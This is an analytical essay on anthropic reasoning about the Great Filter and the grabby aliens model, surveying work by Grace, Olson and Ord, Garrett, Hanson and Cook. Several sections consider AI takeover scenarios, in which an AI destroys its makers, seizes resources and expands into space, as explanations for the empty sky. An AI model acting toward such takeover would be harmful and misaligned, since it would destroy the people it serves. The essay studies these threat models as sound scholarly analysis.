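Sandberg and colleagues' defense depends on the possibility that life is extremely rare, and SIA gives almost no weight to that possibility. Katja Grace (2010) used this in *SIA doomsday* to argue that the filter lies ahead of us. Her example, which Hanson describes in his blog post *Very Bad News*, has three possible worlds of three planets each, and the worlds differ only in where the filter is.

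| Where the filter is | Planets that reach our stage | Initial probability | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| Between life and intelligence | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| Between intelligence and space colonization | 3 | 33% | 60% |

Five planets across the three worlds reach our stage, and three of them are in the world with the late filter. If each world had a million planets instead of three, and still only one reached our stage in each world with an early filter, the probability of the late filter would be 99.9998 percent.

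In a passage that Xu quotes, Grace says that SIA would make us fairly confident of a large future filter even if we had thought there was only a one in a billion chance that half the filter was ahead of us. With Hanson's total of 10^22, one star in 10^11 reaches our stage if half the filter, in orders of magnitude, is ahead of us, and one in 10^21 does if only a factor of ten is ahead. The late filter therefore gives 10^10 times as many civilizations like ours, so SIA turns odds of a billion to one against it into ten to one in favor.

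Brian Tomasik once thought the SIA doomsday argument was mistaken. He reasoned that you know so much about Earth's history that no other planet within any reasonable distance could contain your exact experiences. Other civilizations therefore wouldn't add to the number of people who could be you, and should make no difference under SIA. He withdrew the objection in *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* because he had compared only hypotheses on which he already existed. The chance that Earth gets life, and so that you exist at all, is 1/4 if only one of four planets gets life, but 1 if all four do.

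In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace applied SIA, SSA and Neal's full non-indexical conditioning to the filter. SIA and Neal's rule reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while the result under SSA depends on details such as the reference class. She concluded that we should raise our estimates of this risk if we are confident that one of the three is correct. Hanson, who accepted SIA because it blocks the ordinary doomsday argument, wrote that he had "drastically" increased his estimate of existential risk.

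### Olson and Ord's formula

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, worked out the size of the shift for civilizations that spread from galaxy to galaxy. Let γ be the rate at which civilizations reach our stage in a given volume of space, f the fraction of them that go on to expand, and v the speed at which they do so. The share of space that is still empty today is

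e^(−γ f v³ s),

where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. SIA weights each combination of values by the number of civilizations at our stage that find themselves in empty space, which is proportional to γ times this share. Olson and Ord have very little idea what γ is, so they give equal probability to each order of magnitude, which means a prior proportional to 1/γ. The two γ factors cancel, and adding up over all values of γ leaves 1/(f v³ s). A prior P(f) therefore becomes

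P(f)/f,

rescaled so that the total is 1. The more often civilizations expand, the fewer of them there can be while space stays as empty as we find it. If f is half as large, there is room for twice as many civilizations like ours.

Suppose f is either 1 percent or 50 percent, and you think the two are equally likely. Dividing each value's probability by f gives odds of 50 to 1 in favor of 1 percent. Your estimate of humanity's chance of expanding then falls from 25.5 percent to about 2 percent. The shift depends on how unsure you were about f, and someone already certain of its value would not change their estimate.

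The same rule applies to each independent obstacle. If f is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance that survivors expand, SIA lowers our estimates of both, so we can't attribute the whole shift to civilizations that survive but don't expand. For example, if the chance of survival is equally likely to be 10 or 80 percent, SIA lowers its average from 45 to 18 percent. This applies only to dangers that all civilizations share, because a danger peculiar to Earth doesn't affect how many other civilizations there are.

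Surveying the sky would not reverse this. Olson and Ord find that even a perfect search with no detections would not change the estimate of f. If humanity expanded successfully, that would restore the original prior, but too late for the forecast to be useful.

Olson and Ord propose an indirect test. SIA weights each possible top speed v by 1/v³, so if you initially think the fastest practical speed is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent of the speed of light, SIA makes you 99.9 percent sure of the lower figure. Olson and Ord therefore expect Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to nearby stars at 20 percent of the speed of light, to meet frustrating and unforeseen difficulties. If much faster craft turned out to be practical, that would discredit this use of SIA along with its pessimism about survival. Starshot's failure would be much weaker evidence in its favor, since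 ambitious space projects often fail for ordinary reasons.

### An AI that expands is not the filter

People suggested AI as a late filter almost as soon as the idea of the filter appeared. In a 1996 email exchange, someone worried that everything would collapse unless AIs could contain ruthless systems. Hanson (1996), in *Re: The Great Filter*, replied that a filter ahead of us would leave humanity a 1 in 10^20 chance of starting a wave of colonization. But his 1998 essay also describes small, self-copying machine intelligences as possible star travelers, which is a problem for the suggestion because such machines could colonize space themselves.

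An AI that destroyed its makers to gather resources would have the same reasons to spread to other stars as its makers had, and its solar collectors would be just as visible. If most civilizations produced such an AI, the sky would be full of machines instead of their makers. We would see machines traveling at almost the speed of light only shortly before they arrived, but they would probably have reached our galaxy before we evolved. An AI that takes over and spreads therefore can't explain why space looks empty.

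Grace applied this to forecasts of AI. If we are about to build an AI that spreads through the reachable universe, our star is about to pass the entire filter. Nobody else within sight seems to have done so, so the whole filter would have to be behind us, and very few civilizations would reach our stage. SIA counts against this scenario by a factor as large as the extra filtering the scenario requires. This makes both peaceful colonization and colonization by a hostile AI less likely.

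The table applies Olson and Ord's formula to four views of what usually happens to civilizations like ours. The assumed share of these civilizations that expand is 50 percent under the first two views and 1 percent under the others. The initial probabilities are only for illustration.

| What usually happens | Initial probability | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| The makers expand | 30% | 1.5% |
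| AI destroys its makers and expands | 30% | 1.5% |
| AI destroys its makers but does not expand | 10% | 24% |
| Something else prevents expansion | 30% | 73% |

The probability that AI usually destroys its makers falls from 40 to about 26 percent, but the probability that it does so without then expanding into space more than doubles. How far SIA reduces the total risk from AI therefore depends on how much of that risk involves expansion. People who think a superintelligence would almost certainly seek resources in space should expect the largest reduction.

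Grace says that under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should strongly expect no AI expansion if the reference class includes AIs, and strongly expect AI expansion if it doesn't. Both claims come from the doomsday argument. The second is too strong, because if the reference class contains only humans, SSA raises the probability of every future with few humans, and AI takeover gets only part of that increase.

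### AI disasters that leave the sky empty

Several kinds of AI disaster are consistent with an empty sky. Somebody could use AI to design a virus that kills everyone. AI in weapons systems could turn a border clash into a nuclear war. An AI could destroy the people who maintained its power plants and chip factories, then break down. Or a government could use AI to hold power permanently and forbid anyone to leave the planet. Grace's argument is no reason to worry less about any of these, and if they threaten every civilization, SIA implies that they are more likely than we would otherwise think.

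Most of these disasters require AI that is dangerous but limited, or that stays under somebody's control. An AI able to run its own industry without people could probably send out space probes. SIA therefore also favors the possibility that AI never reaches that level, which would lower the risk of takeover for a different reason. This doesn't imply that AGI is far off, because AGI could arrive and never leave Earth.

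### Garrett's proposal

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett makes the fullest case that AI is the filter. He argues that AI develops much faster than space travel, so every civilization reaches superintelligence while it still lives on one planet, and disaster follows within 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other terms, the Drake equation gives N = 0.01 × L, where N is the number of civilizations in the galaxy that are sending radio signals and L is the number of years each one sends them. If L is 100 to 200 years, N is only 1 or 2, which would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

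The factor of 0.01 means that a new civilization appears in the galaxy every hundred years. At that rate, 100 million would have appeared over the past ten billion years. If AI stopped all but one in a million, a hundred would still have survived to expand, and most estimates put the time needed to settle the galaxy at around ten million years. So for AI to explain the empty sky, it would have to destroy almost every civilization that builds it, and then nearly always disappear or remain where it was built.

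Garrett sees part of this difficulty. He accepts that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel, and he takes the absence of galaxy-spanning civilizations as a sign that both the makers and their AI perish. A nuclear war that AI had helped start could destroy both. But in his other example, a superintelligence releases a virus to kill its makers, which would leave the AI alive. He doesn't explain why AIs that survived this way would fail so consistently. If life is rarer than the optimistic values he assumes imply, as many biologists think, AI isn't needed to explain the silence.

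A year later he offered a different explanation. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggests that advanced civilizations may be common and long-lived but soon switch to technology that we can't detect. If technology grows exponentially at a rate α, the time for which we could detect a civilization is

(1/α) × ln(K_max/K_min),

where K_min and K_max are the lowest and highest levels of technology that we can detect. Garrett guesses that K_max is a million times K_min, so the logarithm is about 14. If technology doubles every five years, α is 0.14 and the window lasts 100 years. If AI shortens the doubling time to one year, the window is 20 years.

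He then puts this window into the Drake equation in place of L. Radio silence therefore fits civilizations that die after a century just as well as those that stop using recognizable radio after a century but live for millions of years, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Neither explanation accounts for why nobody has visibly rebuilt the stars around us.

### Could AI expand quietly?

One answer is that machines might spread without rebuilding anything. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers civilizations whose AI can run, repair and extend industry in space with little help from people. Sending probes would then take few of their resources. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy and could cross the galaxy in around ten million years. Ivliev argues that a sensible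 AI would send such probes, carrying archives, instruments and perhaps genetic material, as insurance rather than to build an empire. Astronomers looking for galaxies that glow with waste heat would not notice the probes.

If AIs usually expand this unobtrusively, Grace's conclusion about AI no longer follows. Such AIs could be common while the stars looked untouched and young civilizations like ours kept appearing among them, so SIA would give no reason to consider these AIs less likely.

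But Ivliev doesn't think the galaxy is full of quiet probes. If even one old civilization in our part of the galaxy had passed this stage, he would expect us to find artifacts in or near the solar system, and nobody has found any. He concludes that such civilizations probably never arose close enough to reach us, and he places the filter before AI takes over industry in space. He guesses humanity could reach that point in 50 to 200 years. The searches so far are weak evidence for his conclusion, since a small dead probe on the Moon or an asteroid would be easy to miss. He also has no evidence that the obstacle is AI rather than the origin of life, and accepts that either could be rare.

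Hanson's point about competition also makes it harder to explain the empty sky by quietness. Nearly every civilization, and every faction within it, would have to stay quiet, since those that use more resources tend to outgrow the rest. Quietness is also least likely in the AIs that people fear most, because an AI that killed its makers for their resources would have little reason to leave most of the galaxy alone.

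### If most people like us are simulated

Grace's argument assumes that people in our apparent situation live only on planets where intelligent life has evolved but not yet expanded into space. Xu and Shulman reply that a civilization that had expanded could simulate many more such people.

Suppose that either a billion civilizations reach our stage and all of them fail, or only one reaches it and then expands. Without simulations, SIA favors universal failure by a billion to one. But if there is a one in a thousand chance that the successful civilization simulates a trillion populations like ours, the expected number of simulated populations is a billion, which brings the odds back to even. If the chance is higher, SIA favors success. It is hard to justify letting SIA outweigh ordinary evidence about the filter but not doubts about simulations.

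Xu also argues that the number of simulated people is greatest when expanding civilizations control nearly all resources. Travel between galaxies is quick compared with the evolution of intelligence, so about one expanding civilization in each reachable region is enough to claim almost everything there. More civilizations would only divide the same resources. SIA therefore counts against a filter strong enough to leave most of the universe unused, but it does little to settle whether most unsimulated civilizations at our stage fail.

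The empty sky would also be weaker evidence, because simulators could show us any sky they liked. Once simulated people count as observers, SIA no longer gives a reason to think that AI takeovers are rare, because an AI that had destroyed its makers could be running the simulations.

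## Humanity's early date and the grabby aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) think alien civilizations are probably on their way to us, although none seems to have reached us yet. Their main evidence is how early we appeared. We arose 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, but the dimmest stars last about 20 trillion years. They argue that this is suspiciously early unless something will soon stop new civilizations from arising.

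### Why our date looks early

About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun. If planets around the longest-lived of them, small red dwarfs, can host advanced life, most opportunities for it lie in the far future. Several astronomers had noticed this, but nearly all left out the hard steps that evolution may have had to complete. With n hard steps, the chance that a planet produces a civilization grows with the nth power of the time available. A planet habitable for 50 billion years is therefore ten times as likely to produce one as a planet habitable for 5 billion if there is one hard step, and a million times as likely if there are six.

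Hanson and colleagues combined this rule with estimates of when suitable stars form. The table shows what share of all civilizations should have arisen by now if none prevents others from arising.

| Hard steps | Longest time any planet stays habitable | Share that arise by our date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 billion years | under 10.6% |
| 3 | 15 billion years | under 10% |
| 2 | 20 billion years | under 12.4% |
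| 2 or more | over 1 trillion years | under 1% |

Humanity's place in the first tenth hardly needs an explanation. Its early date is a serious puzzle only if evolution needed several hard steps and some planets stay habitable for much longer than Earth, which will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total.

### A deadline set by other civilizations

Hanson and colleagues call a civilization grabby if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it controls. In their model, all grabby civilizations spread at the same speed until they meet one another, and no civilization like ours can arise in space they already hold.

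In the grabby aliens model, a red dwarf planet that would have produced a civilization in a trillion years never does so, because another civilization takes it long before then. Any civilization that arises must therefore arise early, and our date is ordinary among those that do. This explanation doesn't depend on what kind of planet life needs or what path evolution takes.

The model has three parameters, n, k and s. In any small region of space, the chance that a grabby civilization has started by time t is (t/k)^n, as long as no other has arrived first. The power n determines how steeply this chance rises, k determines how common these civilizations are, and s is the speed at which they expand.

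The estimate of n comes from the history of life on Earth. Hard steps divide a planet's habitable period into parts of equal average length. About 1.1 billion of Earth's 5.4 billion habitable years remain, which suggests about four steps, but life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use a middle value of six and consider 3 to 12 plausible. They note that biologists have used the same mathematics since 1953 to explain cancer, which typically requires six or seven rare mutations in one cell. This supports the formula in cases where hard steps exist, but it doesn't show whether human evolution had any.

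The estimate of k assumes that our date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order in which grabby civilizations start. Humanity doesn't have to become grabby for this to work, because the date when it could do so is evidence about k either way. Similarly, someone on another planet who can tell how high she could jump there has learned something about its gravity, even if she never jumps.

The estimate of s comes from the fact that we see no grabby civilizations. The model implies that they already control a third to a half of the universe, and that most of those we could see would look larger than the full Moon. Seeing none is likely only if they expand at nearly the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilization that starts a billion light-years away and spreads at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before it reached us. At 90 percent of the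 speed of light, it would be visible for only about 110 million years.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. In their simulation with six hard steps and expansion at exactly half the speed of light, at least three quarters of new grabby civilizations can already see another one, so it would be somewhat unusual for us to see none.

### When we would meet them

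To simulate the model, Hanson and colleagues scatter possible starting points at random through space, with dates that follow the power law. They then delete every starting point that an earlier civilization would already have reached. They estimate that our descendants, if they expand, will meet another grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

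The model also limits how many quiet civilizations there can be. Suppose that one in R young civilizations becomes grabby and that the others last a million years each. With six hard steps, we should expect at least one other civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy only if R exceeds 10,000, and at least one to be active there now only if R exceeds ten million. Anyone who thinks humanity has a good chance of spreading through space should therefore expect searches for alien signals to fail. SIA favors large values of R, which imply a low chance that humanity becomes grabby, as in the SIA doomsday argument.

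### The doomsday argument in another form

Tristan Cook, who replicated the model in 2022 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that it depends on SSA. Hanson and colleagues treat us as a random draw from a reference class of observers in civilizations that have not yet expanded.

The argument therefore has the same form as the doomsday argument. Suppose that 1,000 civilizations have arisen so far in a vast region of space. If nothing stops new ones, a million will eventually arise, but if grabby civilizations set a deadline by filling the region, only 2,000 will. Under SSA, our chance of being among the first 1,000 is one in a thousand without the deadline and one in two with it, so our early date favors the deadline by 500 to 1. In the doomsday argument, a low birth rank favors a small total number of humans for the same reason.

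SIA, which Hanson accepted in 2010, cancels this shift, because 1,000 civilizations are in our position either way.

The result also depends on leaving the inhabitants of grabby civilizations out of the reference class. If they are conscious, they could vastly outnumber everyone else. Someone who counts them should find it very surprising not to belong to a grabby civilization in a universe full of them. Our position outside one would then be evidence against grabby civilizations instead of for them.

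An early date also doesn't point to aliens in particular, since any deadline on when civilizations can appear would make us typical. Cook notes that vacuum decay could also set such a deadline. Under one set of assumptions, even if only one civilization in a thousand triggered it, bubbles spreading at the speed of light could eventually consume about half the universe.

### Cook's replication

Cook sets priors on eight quantities, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time any planet stays habitable, the share of civilizations that become grabby and the speed at which they spread. He uses three sets of priors, which differ in how many hard steps they make likely. Under the "balanced" set, there is about a 50% chance that fewer than one civilization would arise, on average, in a volume the size of the observable universe. Civilizations are more common under the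 "bullish" set and rarer under the "bearish" set.

Under both SIA and SSA, he then updates on humanity's date, the absence of visible grabby civilizations, and the fact that Earth has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years and will remain so for about one billion more.

Cook also applies anthropic decision theory (ADT), which gives each world a weight in decisions instead of a new probability. He multiplies a world's prior probability by the number of civilizations in it that contain a copy of you and later expand. For a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, he multiplies again by the space each of these civilizations will control. For an average utilitarian, he uses their share of all the space that anyone controls.

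The table shows how much probability, or weight in decisions, goes to our being alone in the observable universe.

| Method | Bullish prior | Balanced prior | Bearish prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, only civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| ADT, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ADT, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

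Using the same reference class as Hanson and colleagues, Cook reaches the opposite conclusion. He is about 85 percent confident that there will be no grabby civilizations in the part of the universe we could ever affect. SSA favors worlds in which we are typical, and if no planet outlasts Earth by much, we are typical even without aliens.

SIA favors worlds where civilizations like ours are as common as they can be without filling the sky. Combined with Cook's priors, which assume that at least 1 percent of civilizations become grabby, this makes it almost certain that there are many grabby civilizations. Someone who thought the share might be one in a trillion could accept that civilizations are common and still expect few grabby ones, as in Grace's argument.

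The ADT results also depend on what happens when civilizations meet. Total utilitarians should normally act as if there were about 40 grabby civilizations in a volume the size of the region we can affect. If they expect winner-take-all wars, they should give more weight to being alone, because more of the future then depends on them. Average utilitarians who expect trade with other civilizations to be very profitable should act as if those civilizations exist.

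Adding simulated people changes little. Cook considers grabby civilizations that simulate their own past and others that simulate a representative sample of young civilizations. Under SIA, the probability that we are alone never exceeds 0.2 percent. Under SSA with all observers and the balanced prior, it is still 85 to 89 percent. SSA with the narrow class gives the same answer as before because that class excludes simulated people.

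In the forum discussion of his report, Cook says that SIA no longer implies doom once his model includes simulations. A commenter replies that it still implies doom for us, since we would almost certainly be in a simulation that ends soon. Cook answers that having our simulation switched off is a different kind of doom from an AI destroying the original Earth.

### One argument with two reference classes

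Cook suspects that Hanson and colleagues wrongly combined two estimates. They infer several hard steps from Earth's timetable, which means comparing us with observers on planets that last about as long as Earth, but they call us early compared with all civilizations, including those on planets that last for trillions of years.

Cook argues that the puzzle disappears if we use either reference class consistently. Among civilizations on planets like Earth, we are not especially early, since star formation is declining and nearly all of them will have appeared within about 50 billion years. If we compare ourselves with all civilizations, the fact that we live on a short-lived planet is strong evidence against there being many hard steps.

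His example has equal numbers of planets that last 5 billion and 100 billion years. With one hard step, a long-lived planet is 20 times as likely to produce a civilization, so one civilization in 21 is on a short-lived planet. With six steps, the factor is 20^6, so only one civilization in 64 million is on a short-lived planet. Finding ourselves on a short-lived planet therefore favors one step over six by about three million to one, which far outweighs the slight preference for several steps from Earth's timetable.

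Hanson replied in a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, that this only repeats his own point. He argued that without a deadline, one has to assume either few hard steps or short-lived planets, and that a deadline makes both assumptions unnecessary. He added that Cook's priors already favored those assumptions. The priors for the number of hard steps have medians of 0, 1 and 3, and the prior for the longest habitable time has a median of about 10 billion years, although the median planet lasts about 5,000 billion years.

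Hanson also separates two reasons why living on a short-lived planet favors a low limit on how long planets stay habitable. If long-lived planets are barren, Earth is one of fewer candidates, but this effect is only a factor of ten for each hundredfold cut in the limit. The power law has a much larger effect, because a planet that lasts 4,000 times as long is 4,000 times as likely to produce a civilization if that takes one hard step, and 16 million times as likely if it takes two. Hanson says a deadline cancels this larger effect, since the extra time is useless once another civilization has taken the planet.

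In the forum discussion, Cook concedes that his prior for the number of hard steps was naive because it ignored what biologists know about particular steps. But he stands by his objection to mixing reference classes and argues that the deadline cancels only part of the effect. If planets first became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and the deadline comes at 20 billion, a long-lived planet still has 15 billion years, three times as long as one that lasts 5 billion. With six steps, that makes it 3^6, or 729, times as likely to produce a civilization. The deadline also has to fall within a narrow range, since an earlier one would have prevented us from existing and a much later one would still make our arrival early.

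Cook is right that Hanson and colleagues need a single reference class, but Cook's main priors did give long-lived planets little chance, as Hanson says. Cook also tried a wider prior, with only a 0.3 percent chance that the longest habitable time is below 10 billion years. The update raised that chance to 55 percent and still left a 58 percent probability that we are alone. Hanson objects, correctly, that about 60 percent of the updated probability is on scenarios with too few grabby civilizations to set a deadline. But that share is a result of the update, and it suggests that a deadline is the weaker explanation unless we have independent reasons to think that long-lived planets are habitable.

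Cook agrees that, under SSA, someone certain that such planets can host advanced life should expect grabby civilizations. How strongly they should expect them still depends on their other priors. When he spreads these priors evenly over wide ranges and sets the longest habitable time to at least 30 billion years, the probability that we are alone is 59 percent. It falls to 40 percent if he assumes only that we are outside any grabby civilization's territory and allows that we might have missed one in the sky.

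### Are red dwarf planets barren?

The astronomer David Kipping prefers the simpler explanation that creatures like us can't develop around red dwarfs. He also objects, in a video that Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, that we don't know whether the hard-steps model is true, and that no experiment could rule out aliens who arrive almost as soon as their light does.

Planets around red dwarfs face serious problems. Many keep one side permanently facing their star, and flares may strip away their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that nearly all of these planets would have to be barren to remove the puzzle, not just somewhat less suitable than Earth. They think such a claim assumes that advanced life must follow a path like ours, and they suggest that ocean-covered planets would escape most of the problems.

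But the chance of completing the hard steps may depend on more than time. A commenter on Cook's report quotes an earlier formula of Hanson's in which the chance also depends on the volume where life can exist and on how much energy life uses there. Each factor is raised to the power n, the number of hard steps, so a red dwarf planet that lasts ten times as long as Earth but has a tenth of the biological activity has no advantage, whatever n is. Red dwarf planets could then have plenty of life without making us look early.

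Evidence about these planets would matter a great deal under SSA but would hardly change the conclusion under SIA, which favors grabby civilizations either way. Kipping's complaint about testing applies mainly to the version with fast, conspicuous aliens. If grabby civilizations change their space only subtly, they could also be slower, and Hanson and colleagues predict that astronomers would find long circular arcs in the sky at the borders of their territory.

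### Is humanity a random sample?

In *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*, Lorec objects to treating humanity as a random draw. A deadline may explain why young civilizations are early, but if later civilizations are full of conscious beings, it doesn't explain why any particular person is alive now rather than later. Restricting the sample to humans would avoid this problem, but Lorec sees no reason to include *Homo sapiens* and exclude Neanderthals or other intelligent species.

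Lorec's own explanation is that most civilizations accidentally create an AI that pursues its own goals, eliminates conscious life and keeps the available energy for itself. Nearly all conscious beings would then live in young civilizations. This explanation is compatible with the grabby aliens model, which requires expanding civilizations to prevent new ones from arising but doesn't require them to be conscious. However, it has the same weakness as the earlier argument that AI will not be conscious, since its support comes from SSA and not from anything we know about AI.

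A commenter rejects the question, arguing that you are your parents' child and could not have been born in another era, so no lottery could have placed you elsewhere. Defenders of SSA can repeat that they are describing ignorance, not a lottery. But Hanson and colleagues start from the known date, and it is hard to say what someone who knew astronomy but not the age of the universe should have believed before learning the date.

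### What the model implies about AI

An AI could be the grabby civilization that comes from Earth. Cook counts a civilization as becoming grabby even if its AI destroys it and then expands. A high share of civilizations becoming grabby could therefore mean that most survive and flourish or that most lose control of their AI. The model can't distinguish between these outcomes, because expansion would fill space and set the same deadline in either case.

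The number of grabby civilizations affects how much is at stake. Cook puts the region we can still affect at about 4.5 percent of the volume of the observable universe. If we are alone, whatever expands from Earth could take all of it. In the world that best fits our observations in Cook's simulations, a volume the size of the observable universe contains about 7,000 grabby civilizations, and one from Earth would get about 0.1 percent of the region we can affect. In a world that a total utilitarian using anthropic decision theory (ADT) should take seriously, it would get 31 percent.

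An AI that wiped out humanity and never left Earth would leave the reachable universe empty if we are alone. If grabby civilizations are common, others would eventually settle most of it, and how much was lost would depend on whether they did anything valuable with it. Cook thinks the most practical lesson is about how to design AGI. If an AI's values or commitments become permanent, its designers may be able to make it less likely to fight other civilizations, which would presumably also be run by AIs.

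The economist Wim Naudé goes further and recommends speeding up AI development as a precaution. He relies partly on the dark forest hypothesis, which holds that civilizations hide because revealing themselves invites attack. The grabby aliens model gives little reason to hurry. In Cook's best-fitting world, the chance that light from a grabby civilization first reaches us in the next century is about one in 20 million. If humanity expands at half the speed of light, waiting a hundred years would reduce the volume it could reach by about two parts in 100 million.

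The model also doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive. Hanson and colleagues assume only that if a civilization becomes grabby, it does so within about ten million years of reaching our stage, which they treat as practically instantaneous. So AGI in 2030 and AGI in the year 100,000 would fit the model equally well.
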